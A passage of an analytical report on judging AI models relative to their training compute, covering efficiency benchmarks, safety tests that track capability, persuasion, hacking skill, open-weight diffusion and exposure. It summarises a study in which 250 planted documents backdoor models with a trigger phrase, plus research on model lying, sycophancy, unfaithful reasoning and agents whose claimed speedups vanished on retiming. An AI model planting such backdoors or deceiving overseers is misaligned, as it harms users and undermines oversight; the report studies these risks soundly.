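Calculating a residual requires a figure for training compute, which the developers of the strongest models rarely publish. Several public benchmarks instead adjust scores for something easier to observe, such as a model's size, the time a training run takes, the price of an answer or the power a chip draws. These measure different kinds of efficiency, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Only the benchmark based on training time comes close to measuring whether somebody has found a better way to train, which is what a compute-relative assessor wants to know.

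### The theoretical case for adjustment

The best-known argument for adjusting scores comes from the computer scientist François Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The definition accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it already knows. Skill alone is a poor measure because a system with unlimited training data can become very good at any number of tasks and still be unable to handle a new one.

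*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency as Chollet defines it. That efficiency is also about information rather than operations, dollars or watts. A model that learned a game from three examples by running a data center for a month would be efficient by his definition despite all the compute it used. So Chollet's argument supports adjusting for experience, but it doesn't show that dividing a score by compute or cost measures intelligence.

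### Why simple ratios favour weak models

The obvious way to adjust a score is to divide it by the resource. AIMultiple, a consultancy, publishes an "intelligence density" index that does this with active parameters, training compute and price. The trouble is that scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute, so the number on the bottom grows far faster than the number on top. The four invented models from the first section show the result:

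| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Points per 10²⁴ FLOP | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash (weak, on trend) | 10²⁴ | 41 | 41 | +1 |
| Birch (strong, on trend) | 10²⁶ | 79 | 0.79 | −1 |
| Cedar (weak, above trend) | 10²⁴ | 60 | 60 | +20 |
| Oak (strong, above trend) | 10²⁵ | 80 | 8 | +20 |

Ash's simple ratio is five times Oak's, even though Ash is ordinary and Oak's developer has a method that raises scores as much as using ten times the compute would. A developer could top this ranking just by training smaller models. On the same trend, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP would score 20, which is 200 points per 10²⁴ FLOP. A program that guesses at random on a four-option test would rank even higher, because it scores 25 percent with almost no compute.

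The ratio also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for a capability index. Adding 100 points to every score in the table would increase Ash's lead over Oak from 5-fold to 8-fold but wouldn't change the residuals.

Plotting score against compute avoids both problems. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model matches or beats for the same compute or less. Cedar excludes Ash from the frontier and Oak excludes Birch, which leaves the two models with better methods. But the model that uses the least compute is usually on the frontier, however weak it is. The frontier also doesn't show how surprising a model is, whereas a residual does if the assessor has a good reference trend.

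### Size: capability density

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found a better way to adjust for size. They estimate how large a standard reference model would have to be to get the same score, and divide that by the model's actual size:

**ρ = N̂(S)/N**

A model's capability density is ρ = N̂(S)/N, where S is the model's score, N is its number of parameters, and N̂(S) is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score S. A reference model of any size has a density of 1, because N̂(S) equals N. Density is analogous to compute-equivalent gain, but it compares model sizes instead of amounts of compute.

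To find N̂, the team trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula much like the Chinchilla law to their loss on benchmark answers. They used stronger public models to fit an S-curve linking that loss to test scores. They then used the two curves in reverse to convert a test score into a loss and the loss into a size, assuming that the reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

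MiniCPM-3-4B, for example, has a density of about 3, so with 4 billion parameters it performs about as well as a reference model with 12 billion. Llama 1, from February 2023, has a density below 0.1. Among 29 open base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B, released four months earlier, with about 35 percent of the parameters. That is a 2.9-fold gain in density, slightly above the 2.4-fold gain expected from the trend. Tsinghua University, where half of the team works, later reported a doubling time of 3.5 months for February 2023 to April 2025, or about 11-fold growth a year.

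Density ignores the amount of training text, so this result does not mean that training compute fell 11-fold a year. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, a reference model with 7 billion parameters has a density of 1 after training on 1 trillion tokens and about 2.7 after training on 15 trillion, with no change of method. The longer run takes 15 times the compute, and a larger model would have made better use of it. Density is therefore a poor measure of whether training methods have improved, though it is a good guide to what can run on a given computer.

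How much models improve at a fixed size also depends on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 on factual knowledge. If the Densing Law held for facts, accuracy at a fixed size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper accepts that density has increased on reasoning benchmarks. A small, dense model may therefore match an older model several times its size on reasoning but do much worse on factual knowledge.

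Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train for popular benchmarks, which inflates density. The estimates for larger models are extrapolations, because the largest model used to fit the size curve has under a billion parameters. Distillation doesn't automatically raise density, since only one of the distilled or pruned models they checked, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than the model it came from.

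A model's size can also have almost no bearing on how much compute an answer takes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a puzzle solver with only 76,000 parameters that scores 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. It has no training before the test and trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on a gaming chip. Another small solver, the Tiny Recursive Model, has 7 million parameters and scores 45 percent. Dividing score by size makes CompressARC look about 40 times better than the Tiny Recursive Model.

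### Training effort: the nanoGPT speedrun

Another approach is to fix the score and measure the effort needed to reach it. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

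This gives an efficiency gain without a fitted trend, so an assessor doesn't need to know k, the uncertain slope that makes residuals hard to convert into compute. Techniques taken directly from existing papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7 to the contest's 31-fold gain, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6. Most of the gain therefore came from catching up with published research, so the total shouldn't count as a 31-fold advance in the field's methods.

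Training can also get faster without using fewer operations. One record came from switching to a new software library, which made training 30 percent faster. METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level on fixed hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019, while the number of operations needed has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Over seven years, that compounds to a 27-fold to 41-fold reduction in operations. Much of the remaining speedup comes from using chips more efficiently.

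Measurements in dollars also reflect the falling price of computing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. That is a 600-fold drop, or about 2.5-fold a year.

A separate track of the speedrun counts training steps, so chip speed does not affect the result. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks on this track. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. The agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours to find that 2 percent improvement, none of which is counted in the record.

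Training times vary by chance, so trying many versions also produces apparent improvements that aren't real. In a later study, METR (2026) had agents try to beat a training-time record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed, but their improvements disappeared when METR timed the final programs again.

The speedrun's greatest weakness is its small scale, since the starting model had only 124 million parameters. Some ideas do transfer to large models. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, later helped train the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. A new speedrun record is mainly a reason to test a method at a larger scale.

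### Inference cost: price per task

Cost is the most common adjustment for the strongest models because a closed model's price is public even when its size and training compute are secret. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, plots each system's score against its cost per task. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* justifies this by saying that true intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources.

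In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. These four systems show the range of costs:

| System | Score | Cost per task | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13% | $0.000035 | 381,000 |
| NVARC (2025 contest winner) | 24% | $0.20 | 120 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | 38 |
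| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 | 1.7 |

Points per dollar rank these systems in the reverse order of their scores. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, which they built without a neural network. It gets 10,000 times as many points per dollar as Gemini 3 Pro, though they tested it on the public puzzles, so its score isn't strictly comparable with the others. On a plot of score against cost, all four systems are on the frontier, and the trade-off is easy to see. Poetiq's software makes the model check and revise its answers repeatedly, which adds 23 points but costs 38 times as much. The same software running Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well for twice the price, so that version is off the frontier.

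ARC Prize's contests use a fixed budget instead. Entries run offline on limited hardware, and the highest score wins. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026. The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 87 percent on the public leaderboard using four modest chips for twelve hours. Frieder credits many complementary improvements for the result. The system is a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters, and the contest budget doesn't include what the original developer spent on training that model.

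Chollet's definition of intelligence requires a control for experience, which neither a budget nor a price provides. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour code without being told it, which strongly suggests that its training data included similar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

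ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's idea. It consists of games with no instructions, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that systems are scored on how many actions they need compared with people. The score for each completed level is the human number of actions divided by the system's number, squared, up to a limit of 115 percent. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25 percent. But as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the score doesn't count thinking between actions. A system could use an enormous amount of compute on each move without lowering its score.

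ARC Prize reports cost separately from score, and higher scores don't always cost more. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and cost $48,090 for the whole test. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 percent, and the cost was lower, at $26,098, because it finished the games in fewer moves. With software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, the maximum-effort score rose to 98.6 percent and the cost fell to $17,332. The cost per task therefore depends on both the model and its software, and an assessor who tries only one set-up could badly misjudge a model's capability and efficiency.

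Agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, make this problem worse. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), by Kapoor and colleagues, argues that evaluations of agents must control for cost, and plots accuracy against price. The paper also draws straight lines between agents on the frontier, because a user can reach any point on a line by choosing between its two agents at random. Suppose one agent scores 60 percent for $1 a task and another scores 80 percent for $5. Using each for half the tasks gives an average of 70 percent for $3. This mix beats a third agent that scores 68 percent for $4, although neither of the first two agents alone beats it on both score and price.

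The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applied this kind of plot to nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of them, so a higher cost often brought no better performance. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when usage was measured in tokens, but in only one when it was measured in dollars.

A comparison from September 2026 shows the same conflict between two of the strongest models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the average cost of a task in the testing company's Intelligence Index:

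| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Index score | 53 | 53 |
| Output tokens per task | 62,000 | 27,000 |
| Cost per task | $1.99 | $3.26 |
| Cost per task without Google's launch discount | $3.98 | $3.26 |

Prices reflect profit margins and promotions as well as computation. At Google's discounted price, Gemini cost 39 percent less than GPT-6 Astra, even though it wrote 2.3 times as many tokens. Once the discount ends, Gemini will cost 22 percent more, although neither model will have changed. Prices can also hide a technical gain. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model matched its predecessor's index score with fewer tokens, but cost more overall because OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token.

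Even with token counts, an outsider who doesn't know the two models' sizes can't tell which used less compute per task, and so can't compare them at a matched inference budget. Cost per task is still useful for estimating what an attacker would have to pay. That estimate should include the discount, since the attacker would get it too.

### Energy: intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, wanted to know how much work could move from data centers to people's own computers. They divided a model's average accuracy by the average power, in watts, that the chip drew while answering. For each year, they paired the best model that could run locally with the best local chip:

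| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max |
| Success rate | 23.2% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt improved 5.3-fold. The success rate rose 3.1-fold, which the paper attributes to better models, and power draw fell by a factor of 1.7, from about 293 watts to 171, which it attributes to better chips. The measure doesn't count training compute, so a model could score higher simply because its developer used more compute to train it.

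A watt measures how fast a chip uses energy, so accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. A chip that draws 100 watts for ten minutes gets the same score as one that draws 100 watts for one minute if both are equally accurate, even though it uses ten times the energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule, which counts the total energy used. Accuracy per joule improved 18-fold. Better chips contributed a 5.9-fold gain, compared with 1.7-fold for accuracy per watt, because newer chips also answer faster. The measurements cover only the AI chip, not the whole computer, and software readings of power can be off by 10 to 15 percent, according to the paper.

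Intelligence per watt is also a simple ratio, so it has the same bias towards weak systems. A model that got 10 percent of answers right on a 20-watt chip would score 0.005, higher than the 2025 winner. The success rate is more informative for a risk assessor, because it shows how much people can already do with a model on their own hardware, where no company can monitor its use or switch it off.

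## Does danger grow with compute and model size?

Some dangers grow with training compute and others barely change. The risk from a model depends on its dangerous capabilities (the harmful things it can do, such as hacking), its harmful tendencies (how readily it behaves badly, for example by lying to users) and its exposure (how many people use it, for what, and with what safeguards). Compute predicts many capabilities fairly well, so a residual (the gap between a model's actual and predicted scores) can be informative about them. Compute predicts tendencies poorly, and exposure depends mostly on decisions by developers and users after training.

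### Safety tests that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether AI safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. They used principal component analysis to combine results from 12 ordinary benchmarks into a capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. This correlation is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one reverses the other. For the 21 models with known or estimated training compute, they repeated the comparison with compute in place of the capability score.

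In every row of this table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% | 83% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% | 80% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% | 34% |
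| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% | −15% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −50% | −32% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% | −91% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% | −86% |

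For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test did. Ren and colleagues found this close link to capability in about half of the safety benchmarks they examined. A developer could train a larger model, score higher on these tests and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

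The WMDP results are the best evidence that a danger can grow with compute. Models trained with more compute correctly answered more of its questions, which cover hazardous knowledge. An assessor could fit a reference trend for this knowledge and look for models above it. But the correlations only compare rankings, so they don't show how much hazardous knowledge a tenfold increase in compute adds. They also come from only 21 models, so a correlation weaker than about 43 percent could easily be chance. The table is therefore poor evidence of any link between compute and bias, jailbreaks or MACHIAVELLI scores.

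*Safetywashing* also shows how to remove capability from a safety measure without using compute. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy on MMLU because it adds the calibration error to a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Measuring the calibration error alone cut the correlation to 20.1 percent.

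### Tendencies barely follow size

Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warned against assuming this without measuring it. Later measurements mostly support the distinction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) separately from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). Models trained with more compute were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their tendency to behave safely.

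*Lie to Me* (2026) examined whether the written reasoning of 12 models faithfully reflected what led to their answers. The number of active parameters explained only 7 percent of the variation in faithfulness. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are the same size, but their faithfulness rates were 56 and 81 percent. GPT-OSS-120B, which has only 5.1 billion active parameters, reached 85 percent.

Other studies found that size has some effect. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger open models tended to deceive less, with size explaining about a third of the variation. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 base models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models were more sycophantic but also more truthful, and the share of risky answers to questions about the models' dispositions did not change with size. Averaging these measures into a single "safety" trend would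 hide the differences between them.

Adjusting for size therefore achieves little for most tendencies. If size explains 7 percent of the variation, the other 93 percent remains in the residuals, so ranking models by residual will give nearly the same order as ranking them by raw score. The differences between models of equal size probably come mainly from their training data and post-training, so an assessor would learn more by comparing a model with its earlier versions.

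Researchers also have no agreed scale for measuring danger to which they could fit a trend. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety tests often didn't. For refusal and bias, the correlations between tests with the same label were frequently close to zero or negative. This may be because safety concepts have many dimensions, rather than because the tests are bad.

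Small samples can also produce false trends. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared how well models avoid false alarms on R-Judge with how safely they behave on AgentHarm, both tests of agent safety. The correlation was −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 across 18 models.

### Persuasion depends more on post-training

Models' persuasiveness grows with compute, but other factors can easily outweigh the effect. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement afterwards between people the model tried to persuade and a control group.

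Each tenfold increase in pre-training compute added 1.59 percentage points to the effect, with a 95 percent interval of 1.07 to 2.13. Dividing any other gain by 1.59 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would match it:

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 | 160× |
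| Reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 | 29× |
| Prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28× |
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 | 1.9× |

The two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart and are thought to have used the same pre-training compute. The 160-fold figure is rough because the interval for the slope gives a range of 44-fold to 1,900-fold, but even a 44-fold gain from post-training alone is large.

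Persuasiveness rose clearly with compute only among models with the same post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a set of open models identically for conversation and found that a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimated gain was 0.32 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5.5 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4o but was less persuasive than a newer version of GPT-4o. An assessor who wants a residual for persuasion should therefore compare models with the same post-training, which is rarely possible for commercial models.

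A small model can also become as persuasive as one trained with far more compute. With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the older GPT-4o, which took about 50 times as much compute to train. But the reward model was a version of GPT-4o and chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, so Llama's training compute understates the compute behind this result.

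The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models made more factual claims. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. The absolute effect is already large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models persuade better than human experts in written conversation.

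### Hacking skill can change at similar compute

A developer's choice of training data can also change a dangerous capability. One example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) summarizes Moonshot's finding that hacking ability rose steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the released version's training but kept general programming tasks.

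Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
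| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Moonshot hasn't published the training compute of either version of K3.1 Pro, but both build on the same base model and should have used similar amounts. Total training compute therefore can't explain why removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Model size can't explain the much larger rise from K3 either, because all three versions have about the same number of parameters.

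After the removal, the released model's hacking score is below what its compute could have produced, but its hacking ability is still high enough to worry about. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment in July, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by December, K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks.

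Reducing hazardous training data doesn't always reduce a model's hazardous skills. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a study of OpenAI's open models, found that gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on biology tests, although gpt-oss had half as much biology-related pre-training data. Assessors therefore have to measure those skills even after developers remove hazardous data.

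### Biological models need their own trend

Specialized biological models train on sequences such as DNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and they use far less compute than leading language models. For this reason, a 2023 US executive order set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The 6ND formula gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its training, a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B.

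A reference trend for language models can't be used to judge Evo 2, a DNA model that couldn't pass a written exam however well it modelled a virus. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests DNA models on the genetic sequences of viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants, while OpenAI's biological risk tests for language models include written questions, laboratory protocols and virology troubleshooting. A language model might help a novice with laboratory work and a DNA model might help an expert design a sequence, so a score for one can't replace a score for the other.

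Compute-relative tracking could still work for specialized DNA models if the assessor fitted the trend to their scores on DNA tasks. Many developers filter hazardous sequences out of their training data, which would complicate the comparison. A model could score on trend for harmless organisms but well below it for dangerous viruses.

### Poisoning and the wrong denominator

Dividing a risk by training dataset size can hide the risk. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models usually train on more text, so that assumption implies they are harder to poison.

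Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

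The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, the two extremes look like this:

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed, as measured | 250 | 250 |
| Documents needed if a fixed share of 0.0035% were required | 250 | 5,400 |
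| Documents needed if a fixed share of 0.1% were required | 7,100 | 155,000 |

Tracking the percentage would have made the larger model look over 20 times harder to poison, even though the attacker's work was the same for both. The number of documents is the better measure because it is what the attacker has to supply. Nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough for much larger models or more harmful attacks. In related experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

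Researchers still often report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a finding that replacing 0.001 percent of a medical model's training tokens with misinformation made its answers more harmful. In a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, that percentage would be 150 million tokens. Without tests at several dataset sizes, a reader can't tell whether the attack needs that percentage or a fixed amount of text.

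### Exposure grows with use

Model size affects exposure because it determines who can run a model. At four bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. That is too much for a home computer, but people can rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model. As AISI points out, users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and its developer can't recall it.

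The number of uses matters as much as the rate of bad behaviour. Suppose a model takes a harmful action once in every million tasks and performs 100 million tasks a day, causing 100 incidents a day. If the next version halves the rate but performs 300 million tasks a day, it will cause 150. The new version is safer per task but does more harm in total. If it is also more capable, each incident could do more damage.

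### What to adjust for

An adjustment is useful if the risk actually depends on the quantity in the denominator or the reference trend:

| Risk | Measure of present danger | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking or weapons knowledge | Success rate with good tools | Score expected for training compute, with a separate trend for each skill |
| Persuasion | Change in opinion against a control group | Score expected for compute, among models with the same post-training |
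| Lying, sycophancy and other tendencies | Rate per task and total incidents | The same developer's earlier models on the same tasks |
| Misuse of biological models | Results on hazardous biological tasks | Other biological models with similar compute and data |
| Data poisoning | Number of documents an attack needs | Number of documents an attacker could plant |

Adjusting for compute is therefore mainly useful for capabilities, and even there it should never lower an estimate of present danger.

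## What would each way of tracking miss?

Tracking absolute capability would miss dangers that don't exist yet, while a compute-relative measure would miss those that emerge just when growth in compute predicts they will. How much harm each omission does depends on what happens after the first model gains a dangerous capability, especially how soon other developers can build a model that has it too.

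### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, treat performance as something a developer buys:

**p = A(H(i))**

A developer invests i dollars, which buys an amount of compute H(i), and A converts that compute into performance, p. Cheaper chips improve H, and better algorithms improve A. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

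The same improvement lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives each developer a better model for the same money (the performance effect). A method that helps small developers catch up therefore also helps the largest ones move ahead.

Suppose three developers can afford 10²⁶, 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, and the largest has just reached a danger line. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, a hundredfold difference in compute is worth about 0.77 units, and better methods add about 0.3 units a year. If budgets stay fixed and everyone has the same methods, the developers' positions relative to the line are:

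| | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | At the line | 0.77 below | 1.55 below |
| After 2.6 years | 0.77 above | At the line | 0.77 below |
| After 5.2 years | 1.55 above | 0.77 above | At the line |

Smaller developers reach the same capabilities, but always later than the biggest spenders. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in those spenders' models and then spread. They make an exception for specialized models, such as the protein predictor AlphaFold, which used less than a thousandth of GPT-3's compute.

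The biggest spenders keep raising their budgets. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Better methods account for about 0.3 units of that, and the rest is what a 4.5-fold yearly increase in compute would add. A developer with a fixed budget therefore falls further behind, unless the task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so leaders had little left to gain and others could catch up.

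Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. It lasts 2.6 years for the second developer in the table. Defenders can use this time to prepare, for example by having the stronger model find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The extra time helps less where attacking is easier than defending. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Developers can also waste the critical period by not testing for the capability, or end it immediately by publishing the model's parameters.

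### How long the interval lasts now

The real interval is much shorter than 2.6 years, in large part because some developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so one well-funded company can end the interval for everybody, including people who could never train a model themselves. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index.

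In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days each open-weight release came after the first public closed model to match its score. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. It was still the best open-weight model on December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

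These counts start when a closed model becomes public. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The critical period starts at discovery, so it could be longer than the measured lag, but the extra time helps only the people the developer tells.

The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Hacking has its own lag:

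- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of a closed model from the previous December, but its hacking ability was similar to that of one from February.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the same model 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models through most of 2025.
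- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the figure in the title for its successor, GLM-5.3.

An overall score can hide a much larger gap in one skill. Raschka puts Kimi K3 only 95 days behind at release. But in a joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), K3 did not gain the ability to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

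GLM-5.3 shows what can happen when the interval ends. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, or break-in programs, from start to finish on its own. It gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but other testers also found the model dangerous. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

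People can run smaller models at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In the analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks. Newer scores are consistent with a lag of 6 to 12 months. In February 2026 a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 147.3 of OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier.

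Access also widens for people who pay a company to run a model for them. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

### A weak model with a strong method

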